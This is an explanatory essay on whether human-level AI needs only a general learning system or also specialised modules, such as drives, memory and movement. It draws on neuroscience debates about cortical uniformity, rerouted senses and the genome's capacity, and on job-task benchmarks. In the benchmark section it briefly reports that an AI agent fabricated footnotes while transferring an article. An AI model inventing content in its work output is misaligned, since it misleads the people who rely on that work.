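# Whether human-level AI needs only a general learning system or also specialised modules such as motivation

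## The question and the ideas behind it

Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about what a machine would need to do the work that people do. Some think that one general-purpose learning system, given sufficient size and data, will acquire every ability a job requires. Others think that some abilities, usually motivation, planning, memory and the control of movement, need specialised modules. Both camps argue from the human brain, the only known system that can do all human jobs, and from recent commercial AI systems. The answer also affects forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive. Today's systems might need only more computing power and data if a general learner is enough, but a missing module that nobody knows how to build could delay human-level AI by years.

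### A job and a test score

"Human-level AI" has no settled meaning. A stricter notion is human-substitutable AI, which can take over nearly any job a human does without people rearranging the work around it. For example, a staff writer at Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, analyses data, drafts an article, revises it after colleagues comment, and copies the finished text from Google Docs to the newsletter platform Substack, where the footnotes have to be added by hand. A human-substitutable AI could start with the same accounts and instructions as a new employee and cope when the job changed. If Epoch had to hire a person to check the footnotes, or redesign its publishing to suit the software, the AI would be useful but not human-substitutable. A human-substitutable AI would also have to manage nearly every other job, including a plumber's.

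Looser definitions are common. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, a report published by the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that could "readily" perform practically all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional, where "readily" allows organisations up to a year to adjust their workflows. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult as its standard. Neither definition covers physical work. Definitions of this kind specify what a system can do but not how it is built. Under the Open Philanthropy definition, for example, AGI could be a single system or many working together.

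A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and a high score on one is weak evidence that a system could hold down a job. By February 2026 the best models matched industry experts on GDPval, a benchmark of realistic job tasks that OpenAI built with the help of hundreds of specialists. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) describes what happened when a writer gave leading AI agents three real tasks from a newsletter job. One agent built a web interface for an economic model, which ran but produced wrong predictions and lacked features. Another wrote an article, but after two rounds of feedback and about forty comments, the writer still preferred to redo it from scratch. A third moved an article's main text to Substack but made up the footnotes. The writer argues that benchmark designers have to choose clean, closed-ended tasks so that answers can be scored quickly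 and automatically, and that real work is messier.

Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models newer than those agents on real Epoch tasks. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, even though two of them led its general index of AI capabilities. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, offers one reviewer's impression of how this can happen, which is that the OpenAI model solves extremely hard problems but has great trouble working out what the user wanted.

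Ren, Hausenloy and colleagues (2025) introduced the Remote Labor Index, which tests AI agents on real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Human judges decide whether each result is at least as good as the one a paid professional delivered. At launch, the best agent met this standard on 2.5% of the projects. By 10 November 2026 the top score had reached 41.3%, achieved by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, according to the Dutch site Welingelichte Kringen (*Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?*, 2026). The 240 projects include no manual work, no conversations with the client and nothing that runs for months, so even a perfect score would not show that AI can fully substitute for human workers.

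It is also unclear how much of the rise comes from the models themselves. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes an earlier round of results in which the newer models came with stronger "scaffolding". This scaffolding, also called the harness, is the software around an AI model that supplies its tools, memory and control loop. Engineers write the harness by hand, so a better score may show the value of the learner, of the parts around it, or of both.

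### How a machine learns

Nearly all of today's leading AI systems are neural networks, which are programs made up of many simple units in layers. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results, applies a simple fixed function and passes the outcome on. Training sets these weights. A computer feeds the network an example, measures how far the output is from the desired one, works out whether raising or lowering each weight slightly would reduce the error, and moves every weight slightly in that direction. It repeats this an enormous number of times. "Learning from scratch" means that the weights start out random, so the network produces nothing useful until it has learned something.

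A large language model (LLM) is a very large neural network that processes text. In the first stage of its training, called pretraining, the network learns to predict the next word or word fragment in a huge collection of writing. The word that actually comes next serves as the correct answer, so nobody has to label the examples. To predict well, the network must learn grammar and many facts, and people disagree about how much else it learns.

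Reinforcement learning starts from actions. The system does something, and a rule called the reward function assigns a number, the reward, to what happens. The policy is the system's way of choosing an action in each situation, and training alters the policy so that total reward goes up. Because reward often comes late, many systems also learn a value function, an estimate of the total future reward to expect from a situation. In symbols:

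V(s) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …]

Here, s is the situation; r₁, r₂ and r₃ are the rewards that follow it; E is the average over possible futures; and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. In chess, the reward might be 1 for a win and 0 for everything else. The reward function then returns 0 until the last move, but a good value function can already estimate the position's value at move twenty. If γ is 1, that value is the chance of winning. Developers now commonly apply reinforcement learning to LLMs after pretraining, for instance by rewarding correct solutions to programming problems.

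In this dispute, the learning core is a single general-purpose system that acquires most abilities from data or experience. A world model is an internal model that predicts what will happen next, including the effects of actions. An innate drive is a built-in source of reward or aversion, such as thirst in animals, unlike a goal that a system learns or a user states in words.

### Parts of the brain and the word "module"

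The arguments from neuroscience concern seven structures:

- The cortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain, handles perception, language, planning and voluntary movement.
- The basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, help to select which action goes ahead; the striatum, their main input, adjusts its connections in response to reward signals.
- The hippocampus lays down new memories of events and places.
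- The amygdala learns which sights and sounds signal danger or reward, and sets off bodily reactions to them.
- The cerebellum, at the back of the head, fine-tunes the timing and coordination of movement.
- The hypothalamus regulates hunger, thirst, body temperature, hormones and much of sexual behaviour.
- The brainstem controls breathing, heartbeat and many reflexes.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, claims in part 3 of *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety* that more than 90% of the brain by volume learns from scratch. He calls this the Learning Subsystem and distinguishes it from a mostly innate Steering Subsystem, chiefly the hypothalamus and brainstem.

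Writers use the word "module" for three different things, which causes much confusion. The first is an innate brain circuit, which genes lay out largely before experience shapes it, such as the circuits that make a dehydrated animal thirsty. The second is a designed module, a component that engineers specify separately, with its own structure, objective or interface. Some AI builders, for example, have added a "global workspace", a shared space where the separate parts of a system exchange information, which Scientific American's *Building Intelligent Machines Helps Us Learn How Our Brain Works* compares to a company's staff meeting. The third is an emergent module, which forms inside a network through training, without anyone designing it. For example, a network that learns to predict text may develop units that track whether a quotation mark is still open, because this helps to predict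 the closing one.

Two people can agree that an AI needs a function and still disagree about whether anyone must build it. The psychologist Steven Pinker and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson disagreed in this way about GPT-3, an early LLM, in an exchange that Aaronson (2022) published as *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* Both thought a capable AI should have a grasp of how the world works. Pinker thought that GPT-3 had no world model and that astronomical amounts of text could at best compensate for the lack. He mentioned a knowledge database and propositional reasoning as examples of mechanisms that engineers might add. Aaronson thought it was an open question whether larger models would develop good representations of the outside world by themselves, and that the following years would answer it. Showing that GPT-3 lacked a world model could not have settled this, because Aaronson's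 question was about what more training would produce.

### Four positions

The simplest position is that a general learning system is enough. Its supporters often cite cortical uniformity, the hypothesis that all areas of the cortex run roughly the same learning algorithm. They also cite the "bitter lesson", computer scientist Richard Sutton's name for the way general methods and more computing power have repeatedly outperformed hand-built knowledge. Alex Albert of Anthropic, which has a stake in the matter, wrote in November 2026 that robotics "will fall to the bitter lesson too" (quoted by Mowshowitz in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*).

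A slightly modified view is that the general learning system also needs a few simple drives. A learner that can predict anything still has no reason to do one thing rather than another, so something must supply rewards, as Byrnes thinks the hypothalamus and brainstem do. This extra part may be small compared with the learning system, but on this view the learning system won't develop it on its own.

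On a more demanding view, the core needs several designed parts. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, has proposed an architecture with separate components for making predictions, evaluating outcomes and choosing actions. Engineers decide what the components are and how they connect, but the system still learns most of their content.

The strongest version of the modular view holds that the mind is a large set of specialised programs with no general core to scale up, so a capable AI would need a comparable collection. This began as a claim about people and does not necessarily apply to machines. Pinker himself separates the scientific question of how humans think from the engineering question of how to build good AI, since an aeroplane can outdo a bird while working differently.

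### The mind as many programs

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, set out the best-known version of this last view in his book *The Society of Mind* (1986). He described the mind as many small processes, or agents, none of them intelligent by itself. When a child stacks blocks, an agent named Builder only activates other agents, which in turn activate still simpler ones that find a block, get it and put it on the tower. Minsky thought intelligence came from the variety and organisation of the agents, and he did not expect any single principle to explain it.

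Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, founders of evolutionary psychology, likened the mind to a "crowded zoo" of programs shaped by natural selection, each suited to one problem that our ancestors faced, such as recognising faces, foraging, choosing a mate or watching for predators. Jacob Cannell quotes the passage in *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine*, where he contrasts this theory, known as evolved modularity, with the idea that the brain is mainly a general learner.

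*The Iron Law Of Intelligence* (Tooby, 2015) applied the theory to AI. Tooby argued that because the world is vastly larger than any brain, evolution kept shortcuts that discard nearly all the information but still work in their own domain. A shortcut that works for one kind of problem misleads on others, so he concluded that no master algorithm for general intelligence exists. In his view, intelligence grows when different programs join together. Joining them is hard because the system has to determine which program should run when, and to translate between programs that store information in different formats. Tooby had experienced this difficulty halfway up a cliff in the Sierra, when his terror of falling conflicted with the need to climb to safety.

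Recent LLMs pose a problem for this argument. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, the entrepreneurship professor Ethan Mollick had one model turn a tiny keyboard into a game console, rebuild a notoriously hard literature course from 1941 and write a research paper on company registrations. The results had faults, mostly of taste and judgement, and the paper was not publishable. Even so, the model handled a far wider range of tasks than one would expect if every domain needed its own purpose-built program. Tooby could still be right that intelligence depends on many specialised programs, since training may have produced them inside the model. But those modules would have emerged from training, so his advice that engineers build up a repertoire of specialised intelligences and network them would not follow.

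Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002) draws a good deal on Cosmides and Tooby but reaches a slightly different view. It describes intelligence as a "supersystem" of many interdependent subsystems, which specialise in internal functions as well as in skills for dealing with the environment. Yudkowsky compared these subsystems to the heart, which supplies oxygen to the whole body rather than serving a single task such as chasing prey, so a person without one would die, not just run more slowly. Similarly, a missing subsystem could stop the whole intelligence from working, while a missing program for mate choice would leave a gap in only one area of life. This puts Yudkowsky closer to those who want several designed parts than the zoo metaphor would suggest.

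Yudkowsky blamed AI's earlier failures on "physics envy", the search for one simple process behind all of intelligence. He thought neural networks were generic, because one could train them on many problems, but not general. His evidence was mostly evolutionary. Natural selection has no foresight, so it had to assemble the human mind from parts that were each useful for some earlier reason. This is better evidence of how evolution reached general intelligence than of whether a designer must take the same route. Yudkowsky granted the point and expected designers to simplify, though with a "healthy dose of anxiety" about leaving out something important. In one of his examples, some evidence from brain injuries suggested that the patch of cortex people use to recognise faces also serves fine visual expertise in general, so a designer who left it out as a human peculiarity could lose that expertise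 too.

Pinker questions the word "intelligence" itself, which he defines as the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment. A strategy that is clever for a basketball team trying to win is stupid for one trying to lose, so he argues that there are as many intelligences as there are goals and environments, and that no "wonder algorithm" covers them all. He adds that a goal is neither intelligent nor unintelligent and has to come from outside the reasoning. This bears directly on motivation, although the outside source could be an innate drive, a reward function or just a typed instruction.

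In a second essay, published in Aaronson's *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!*, Pinker answered the objection that IQ tests do measure a general factor. He compared the factor to a magazine's overall rating for cars. Cars with good engines tend to have good suspension too, but the rating does not explain how an engine works. He wrote that progress comes from engineering aimed at particular problems, and gave self-driving cars as an example. In the first essay he had remarked that nobody used GPT-3 to answer email or write an article except as a stunt. LLMs now do both routinely, which weakens his case somewhat.

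Aaronson replied that a sceptic in the nineteenth century could have asked why one device should ever play music, keep a calendar, carry messages and do difficult sums, yet the general-purpose computer does all of these. His comparison counters the claim that a single machine cannot be so versatile, but a computer does these things only because people wrote a program for each one. The positions differ on whether a learning system can write all its own programs, given enough experience. People have looked hardest for such a system in the cortex.

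## Whether the cortex runs one general learning algorithm

The American neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle proposed in 1978 that all areas of the cortex do the same kind of work. Different areas handle sight, touch, speech and other functions, but they look much alike under a microscope. Almost everywhere, the cortex has about six layers, with similar types of cell and similar connections between them. Mountcastle argued that an area is visual because it receives signals from the eyes, not because its tissue works differently. Under this proposal, genes would still specify which areas connect to which.

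The idea reached AI researchers largely through Jeff Hawkins, an engineer who founded the handheld-computer company Palm before turning to brain theory. In his book *On Intelligence* (2004), he called Mountcastle's paper "the Rosetta stone of neuroscience" and made its claim stronger. According to The Information Philosopher's *Vernon Mountcastle*, Mountcastle wrote only that cortical columns, narrow vertical bands of cells, have a similar processing function. Hawkins introduced the word "algorithm", which means a definite procedure that an engineer could in principle find and run on a computer.

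In Hawkins's theory, the algorithm finds nested patterns, such as letters within syllables within words within sentences, or edges within shapes within faces. Lower areas of the cortex learn the small patterns, and higher areas learn how these combine. Alex Zhu, in *How uniform is the neocortex?*, connects this with predictive coding, a theory of how the brain might use such patterns. Each level of the cortex predicts what the level below should be detecting. The lower level compares the prediction with the signals from the senses, and the two levels adjust until they agree as well as they can. Zhu found some physiological evidence for this in the visual and auditory areas, but only a theoretical account for the prefrontal cortex, which people use for planning. Hawkins has added to his theory since 2004, but he does not claim to have a complete algorithm.

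Jacob Cannell's *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* (2015) extended the claim from the cortex to most of the brain. He defines a universal learning machine as a system that starts with assumptions about which models of the world are likely, a rule for what counts as good, and a general learning procedure, and learns everything else. He thinks genes supply the brain's learning and reward machinery, a rough layout and a small library of simple circuits. He also gives the basal ganglia a larger role than Hawkins does. In his account, they learn to control which cortical areas send their output to which others. Someone comparing two pictures, for example, runs a small learned program that moves information around the cortex. Cannell says that 99.999% of the adult mind is learned, a figure better read as emphasis than as a measurement.

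The neuroscientist Adam Marblestone distinguished three possible meanings of "one algorithm" in *A lightly-edited email conversation between Adam Marblestone and Holden Karnofsky* (2016). The cortex could have a common computation, so that every area processes its signals in the same way. It could have a common learning rule, so that experience changes the connections in the same way everywhere, even if the areas end up computing different things. Or the areas might share only a communication interface, a format for exchanging signals, while each learns and computes in its own way. Marblestone thought a common computation was the least plausible of the three and a common interface the most plausible. The learning rule matters most for AI, because engineers who copied it could leave the rest to training. LLMs are already trained this way, with a single procedure that sets all the weights even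 though different parts of the network come to do different things.

### Rerouted senses

The best-known evidence for a general learning rule comes from ferrets. Mriganka Sur and colleagues redirected the visual pathway in infant ferrets so that signals from the eyes reached the auditory cortex, then used electrodes to test what the cells there responded to. According to Cannell's *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine*, the auditory cortex developed cells that respond to edges at particular angles, which are typical of visual cortex, and became usable for vision. It didn't work quite as well as normal visual cortex, which Cannell thinks may be due to the crude surgery.

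The psychologist Gary Marcus, Marblestone and the computer scientist Thomas Dean think that people read too much into this result, and they give three reasons in *Frequently Asked Questions for: The Atoms of Neural Computation* (2014). First, the experiments involved only primary sensory areas, the first parts of the cortex to receive signals from a sense organ, and these might share a way of recognising patterns that the frontal areas lack. Second, the rerouted auditory cortex kept some of its original properties, and its anatomy changed only partly. Third, to connect the eye to the auditory cortex, the researchers relied on the chemical cues that growing nerve fibres follow, and the visual and auditory areas share some of these cues. The same method might fail with the prefrontal cortex, and Marcus and colleagues knew of no published report of it working there.

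Evidence from blind people does not depend on surgery. Cannell cites brain scans by Thaler and colleagues (2011) of blind people who find their way by clicking their tongues and listening to the echoes. They processed the echoes mainly in what would normally be visual cortex. Other blind people read Braille with the help of the visual cortex. Users of a device that turns camera images into patterns of stimulation on the tongue develop a primitive kind of sight. Evolution can hardly have prepared the brain for any of these tasks. Cannell puts particular weight on echolocation, because a person has to learn to coordinate the clicks, movements and listening very precisely.

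One could object that these results show only that the visual cortex can learn spatial patterns from any sense, since echoes, Braille dots and points on the tongue all form patterns in space, as images do. That ability would fall short of a general learning algorithm. A reader of Cannell's article raised a broader objection, suggesting that the cortex may have a few general types of area, such as sensory and motor, and that areas may be interchangeable only within a type. The reader asked whether anyone had ever rewired the cortex for a drastically different purpose, and Cannell could recall nothing specific.

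*How uniform is the neocortex?* describes another possibility, that each patch of cortex carries several innate programs and visual input switches on the visual one. Stem cells work in a similar way, starting out much the same and becoming skin or muscle cells depending on the signals around them. This would explain the ferrets without general learning. It explains echolocation less well, because the genome is unlikely to contain a program for human sonar, and Zhu ultimately favours a general algorithm.

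Zhu's main reason comes from AI. He used to think that recognising images, producing speech and judging positions in the game of Go probably required quite different mechanisms. Then a single general method, training neural networks on a great deal of data, worked for all three. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero played at a rating of 3,055 without searching through future moves, compared with 3,144 for an earlier version that did search and that beat the European champion 5–0. Zhu concludes that simple learning can produce what feels like intuition in several fields. These AI results show that such algorithms exist, which makes it more likely that the cortex has one. The strength of the argument depends on how similar a network's "intuition" is to a person's.

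### Fixed places and lasting damage

Cortical areas end up in the same places in nearly everyone, and in similar places even across species, which suggests that genes assign their tasks. This would be odd if any part of the cortex could learn anything. A critic of Cannell's article pointed out that artificial networks don't show this consistency. If one trains the same network twice from different random starting weights, different units specialise in different things.

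Cannell replied that genes only need to assign the connections. In his view, the primary visual cortex becomes visual because it is the cortical area closest to the visual input, and the auditory cortex becomes auditory because it is closest to the auditory input. The critic objected that the eyes are at the front of the head while the primary visual cortex is at the back. Cannell answered that signals from the eyes first pass through the thalamus, a relay station in the middle of the brain, so moving the visual cortex closer to the eyes would not save time. He also accepted that brainstem circuits might give some areas a head start before birth, for example by training the visual cortex on crude images of faces.

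This reply explains the sensory areas fairly well. The critic also mentioned that many functions differ between the left and right halves of the brain. The reply explains this less well, because the two halves are nearly mirror images and the distances are about the same on both sides. Some small innate difference probably causes the asymmetry, but it could be very simple and wouldn't have to contain an entire program for the function.

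The critic's second argument was that a general learner should be able to use another patch of cortex when one is damaged. Yet people who lose a particular patch may lose the ability to recognise faces, and often they never fully regain it. Cannell compares this to breaking a computer's hardware, which also destroys the software on it. Recovery then means relearning the skill in tissue that is already used for other things. He adds that many people do recover a good deal after a stroke.

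Both theories can therefore explain lasting deficits, but they predict different outcomes from damage early in life, when less of the cortex is in use. *How uniform is the neocortex?* mentions a man who lost the entire left half of his brain at age five. He grew up to have above-average intelligence, finished college and held a steady job. Evidently the right half could take over much of what the left half normally does. But this is only one case, and the right half has its own version of most areas on the left, so it doesn't show that visual cortex could take over planning.

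The critic also mentioned newborn horses, which can walk and run within hours. Cannell attributes this to innate movement circuits in the brainstem, which some animals rely on more than others. He says that removing the cortex impairs movement much less in rabbits than in large primates. The critic replied that this shows how much a species depends on its cortex, not how the cortex acquired its abilities, which seems right.

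Cannell called the rewiring and echolocation results "decisive" against innate specialised circuitry in the cortex. Elsewhere in the same discussion, he said more cautiously that the brain is "certainly not a pure" universal learning machine, and that different parts probably have different learning rules, though all of them learn. This is a weaker claim than cortical uniformity. An AI designer who accepted it would have to find several learning rules, but could still avoid building vision, language and planning by hand.

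### Differences in the tissue

Mountcastle's argument began with how similar the areas look, but they are not identical. Most of the motor cortex lacks a clear fourth layer. Marcus and colleagues list many other differences:

| Feature | Primary sensory areas | Frontal areas |
|---|---|---|
| Most common type of inhibitory cell | In the visual cortex, about 75% contain the protein parvalbumin | In the prefrontal cortex, about 45% contain calretinin, more than any other type |
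| Spines, the small bumps where cells receive signals | Relatively few | Up to 23 times as many per cell, on average, in the prefrontal cortex |
| Connections that loop back within the area | Less likely | Substantially more likely |
| Activity | Follows the current stimulus closely | Tends to persist after the stimulus |

They also cite a review of 65 genes that are more active in particular regions of the cortex. They think such differences together make it plausible that areas with the same six layers are wired differently and perform different computations.

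Supporters of uniformity know about these differences but interpret them differently. In *How homogeneous is the neocortex?*, a discussion on the forum of Hawkins's company Numenta, a post points out that the primary visual cortex of primates has extra layers, while other mammals see well without them. That would make the extra layers an improvement to a shared method. *Evolution of the neocortex*, from the same forum, attributes this view to Hawkins, and a participant there describes it as a single algorithm with adjustable parameters. Steven Byrnes makes a similar comparison with machine learning, where engineers vary settings such as the size of a network or how fast it learns but keep the same training procedure.

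It is hard to say when a different setting becomes a different algorithm. More spines and more looping connections might only let prefrontal cells combine more signals and hold them longer, or they might give the prefrontal cortex a kind of working memory that no amount of training could produce in visual tissue. Cell counts alone are not enough to tell which is true. *Building functional and mechanistic models of cortical computation based on canonical cell type connectivity* (2025), a more recent review of the anatomy, partly supports both views. It finds that the main cell types and patterns of connection are largely the same across mammals and cortical areas, and that this may reflect a single algorithmic motif. It also concludes that different cell types have different functions, so even a standard circuit would contain several specialised parts.

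Marcus, Marblestone and Dean first made their case in *The atoms of neural computation*, a paper in Science. They argued that nearly four decades after the idea of a standard circuit appeared, neuroscientists still did not agree on what the circuit was or what it did. They suggested looking instead for a set of basic operations, like a microprocessor's instructions, that different cortical areas combine in different ways. Their longer document provisionally lists ten, including recognising things quickly, holding items in working memory, choosing actions, routing information between areas and putting events in order.

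Variable binding, attaching a particular item to a general role, is probably the hardest item on the list to explain. Someone who hears "the dog chased the cat" has to assign "dog" to the role of chaser, and be able to reverse the roles for "the cat chased the dog". One theory involves the prefrontal cortex and the basal ganglia. Activity in one patch of prefrontal cortex acts as an address that determines which other patch the basal ganglia open. The contents of that patch can then be stored, changed or sent on, and the same operation works whatever the contents are. On this theory, variable binding depends on a particular arrangement between the two structures, so a uniform sheet of cortex could not do it alone.

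Byrnes once went through all ten operations and argued that one algorithm could produce them. He imagined a cortex that builds many small predictive models and combines them. A model for "you" predicts that a noun is present, a model for "jump" predicts a verb, and a larger model predicts a noun followed by a verb. Together, these models represent "you jump". He has since warned readers that the piece contains mistakes, and a sketch like this shows only that the operations might share a source.

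Marblestone himself gave a stronger reply in his email conversation with Karnofsky, two years after the Science essay. He said that the list described computations, and that it would perhaps be better to ask about learning rules. By then he was working on a different theory, in which the brain has one powerful learning procedure and many "cost functions", the measures of error that a network learns to reduce. The diversity that he and his co-authors had emphasised might then lie in which errors each area learns to reduce. He still thought the question was open, and said that a "small" number of basic algorithms might mean 20 rather than one. He thought even 20 or 30 would be few enough for neuroscientists to understand and for AI researchers to use.

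Nobody has a good measure of what neuroscientists in general think. *Survey on cortical uniformity* contacted 135 experts and received six replies.

### How much the genome can specify

One argument for general learning needs no experiments. The human genome has about 3.1 billion base pairs, each of which is one of four possibilities and so carries 2 bits of information:

3.1 billion × 2 bits = 6.2 billion bits ≈ 775 megabytes

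The brain has roughly 100 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, the connections between them. To say which neuron a synapse leads to, one has to pick out one neuron in 100 billion, which takes about 37 bits. A full list would need:

100 trillion × 37 bits = 3,700 trillion bits ≈ 460 terabytes

This is about 600,000 times as much information as the genome can hold, even if the genome did nothing else. If each neuron could connect only to 10,000 neighbours, picking one would take about 13 bits, and the total would still be over 200,000 times too large. The genome therefore can't specify each synapse. It has to contain rules for growing the wiring, and the details must come from experience, the physical process of growth or chance. Most of what an adult knows, such as the vocabulary of a language, has to come from experience.

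The genome clearly has room for many compact innate circuits, although it also has to build the rest of the body. Many people are therefore wrong to take the argument further and conclude that the brain can have few innate programs. Suppose an innate circuit has 1,000 neurons and 10,000 connections. Identifying the two neurons that a connection joins takes about 20 bits, so the whole circuit takes 200,000 bits, or 25 kilobytes. A thousand different circuits of this size would take 25 megabytes, about 3% of the genome. Rules of growth could describe them more briefly than a list of connections does. Cannell accepts that the genome can specify every connection in a brain of 1,000 neurons or fewer.

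The calculation also does not show that the cortex is uniform, because the genome's 775 megabytes could hold twenty learning rules about as easily as one. Cannell points out that the human primary visual cortex has 200 million neurons but may need no more genetic instructions than a much smaller structure, because growth can repeat one pattern many times. Marcus and colleagues describe how growth could also make areas different. Cells might carry chemical labels and connect only to cells with matching ones. A rule like this takes up very little of the genome and can affect millions of cells. The cortex would keep its standard layout, but the last stage of wiring would differ from area to area.

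Another version of the argument is based on how quickly the human cortex expanded. Hawkins thinks the few million years it took were too short for evolution to invent many new abilities, but long enough to make more copies of something that already worked. *Three Controversial Hypotheses Concerning Computation in the Primate Cortex* (Dean, Corrado and Shlens, 2012) rightly treats this as a separate question from whether the cortex has a single algorithm. The human brain might be a scaled-up version of a primate brain that already contained many specialised parts. The cerebellum and the thalamus grew too. A small genetic change can also do more than add tissue. Marcus and colleagues mention that slight differences in how cells process the gene GPR56 affect the folding of the cortex near Broca's area, which is important for speech.

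### Whether the cortex would be enough

Even if the cortex runs one learning algorithm and someone copies it, the copy might not be able to do a person's job. The economist Robin Hanson raised this objection in March 2016 on Extropy-chat, a mailing list about future technology. He wrote that some parts of the brain may be simple and large, but others may be small and complicated, and building substitutes for those could take a long time.

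Rafal Smigrodzki, who had spent several years on a failed search for genes that wire one part of the brain, agreed that the lower parts are complicated. Smigrodzki (2016), in *sciam blog article*, describes them as "spaghetti-like" and mostly fixed by genes. Studying them is slow because changing one gene in a mouse and observing the effect takes six months to a couple of years, whereas a programmer can change a learning algorithm and see the first results in five minutes. He thought that, luckily for AI, the complicated parts mainly run the body, while intelligence resides in the cortex and some of the basal ganglia. He also argued that the step from chimpanzee to human intelligence took much less than 9 megabytes of genetic code, a little over 1% of the genome, and guessed that it might have taken only 9 kilobytes.

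Hanson then asked what evidence there was that a good model of the cortex would be enough for a machine to do most jobs. Smigrodzki gave five lines of evidence:

- Damage to parts of the cortex removes particular higher abilities, such as arithmetic, language or recognising objects. A small injury to the brainstem can take away movement or sensation and leave higher abilities intact.
- Brain scans and electrical recordings find activity related to thinking mostly in the cortex, and less of it in structures further away.
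- The brainstem varies little among primates apart from its size. The cortex varies much more, and a large, active cortex goes with better cognitive performance.
- Humans and other primates differ more in the genes that affect the cortex than in those that affect only the brainstem.
- Robotics companies had already reproduced walking and simple handling of objects, apparently with task-specific programs, while large neural networks were taking over the higher functions.

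The first is the strongest, since it shows which abilities people lose when they lose part of the brain. Smigrodzki mentions some exceptions. A large injury to the brainstem can cause unconsciousness. He compares this to cutting off a computer's power supply, which the computer needs to work but which contributes nothing to the calculation. Extensive damage to the cerebellum in adults also impairs thinking in general. But he says that people born without a cerebellum have no significant cognitive problems, and infers that thinking depends only on the cortex. It seems more likely that a growing brain can compensate for a missing cerebellum, and that a normal adult brain does use the cerebellum for thinking.

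The second and third lines show that the cortex is important, which Hanson had not denied. Smigrodzki called the fourth a work in progress. The fifth was largely a guess, since he said he did not know how the robots' programs worked.

Smigrodzki also conceded at the start of his answer that walking, manual dexterity, simple emotions and basic processing of sensations need a lot of activity outside the cortex. This may not matter much if AI is defined to cover only cognitive work. But a human-substitutable AI would also have to do a plumber's job, and by his own account a model of the cortex wouldn't be enough for that. His list also barely covers the hippocampus, the amygdala and the reward signals that reach the cortex from below. Hanson's question therefore remains open for memory, motivation and movement.

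### Which part of the brain today's models resemble

If LLMs already do roughly what the cortex does, whatever they still lack may be something that other parts of the brain provide. Otherwise, they may be missing the cortical algorithm itself.

Byrnes takes the second view. He thinks the cortex runs a more or less uniform algorithm that learns from scratch, that this is the main source of human intelligence, and that nobody has discovered it yet. There are dozens of contradictory theories about what the cortex's six layers do. A correct and complete theory would let someone write a simulation that could see, talk, do science and run a company, whereas the existing simulations are toys. In a comment under *How uniform is the neocortex*, he says he thinks the cortex's most important difference from popular neural networks is that it works by "analysis-by-synthesis". It searches through many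 possible models of what could be causing its input and keeps the ones that would produce that input.

Byrnes also points to deaf children in Nicaragua who, without a language to copy, created a new sign language with its own grammar. He says an LLM trained on no language would never produce one. A reader replied with a 2017 experiment by Igor Mordatch and Pieter Abbeel, in which simulated agents that had to cooperate developed symbols with recognisable meanings. The agents were not LLMs trained to predict text, so the experiment does not contradict Byrnes's claim. It suggests that how a network is trained, and for what, may matter as much here as the learning algorithm.

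Beren Millidge, an AI researcher with a background in neuroscience, disagrees with Byrnes and thinks machine learning has already uncovered many of the cortex's secrets. Someone who cited him against Byrnes added that several other network designs now perform about as well as the transformer, the design behind nearly all LLMs. This might mean that the exact design matters little once a network is large enough, and that the cortex is just one more such design. Another reader objected that these designs might all share a limitation that the cortex doesn't have.

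Comparisons with brain recordings give Millidge some support. Slashdot's *How Much Do AI Models Resemble a Brain?* describes work by researchers at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne, MIT and Georgia Tech, who revisited earlier findings that activity inside language models correlates strongly with activity in the brain's language network. This correlation suggests that the models and the brain represent sentences in related ways. Byrnes's claim is about the learning procedure, and the correlation is much weaker evidence about that, because two very different procedures could produce similar representations from the same language.

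A researcher who had worked on models of the basal ganglia answered Byrnes with a third view. This researcher thought that the cortex and the transformer do roughly the same thing, building a huge predictive model of the world, though the cortex may do it more efficiently. On this view, the larger difference is that LLMs have nothing equivalent to the structures beneath the cortex, so human-level AI would probably be an LLM with extra parts attached. The researcher admitted that this could be a bias from having studied the basal ganglia and not the cortex.

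The comparison is less straightforward for current LLMs than for one trained only to predict text. Developers now also train LLMs with rewards, much as the basal ganglia learn from reward signals, and a software harness can give them files to use as memory. It is debatable whether these additions perform the same functions as the brain structures they resemble or only reproduce some of the results. Byrnes and the basal ganglia researcher could both be right, since Byrnes also thinks the cortex depends on rewards from elsewhere in the brain. An AI might then need both a better learning core and some of the parts around it.

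## What trained networks show about built-in structure

Engineers can test a part of an AI system more directly than neuroscientists can test a part of the brain, because they can remove the part, retrain the system and measure what it loses. DeepMind's Go programs are the best-known example. Engineers can also train a network without specialised parts and look for any that formed during training. A 2026 study of Anthropic's language models is a good example of this second method.

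### The bitter lesson

Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, describes a pattern that recurred over 70 years of AI research. Researchers build their own knowledge of a problem into a program. The program improves for a while, then plateaus, and a general method that uses far more computing power overtakes it. Sutton argues that this happens because computation keeps getting cheaper, so over a period slightly longer than a typical research project, a method that can use more of it beats one that depends on human insight.

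The first example in Rich Sutton's essay "The Bitter Lesson" is the chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. It relied on massive search, to the dismay of most computer-chess researchers, who had tried to use human understanding of the game. Computer Go followed a similar pattern about 20 years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods won a competition in the 1970s against programs that contained knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, researchers used to tell programs to look for edges or cylinders, but neural networks now learn what to look for.

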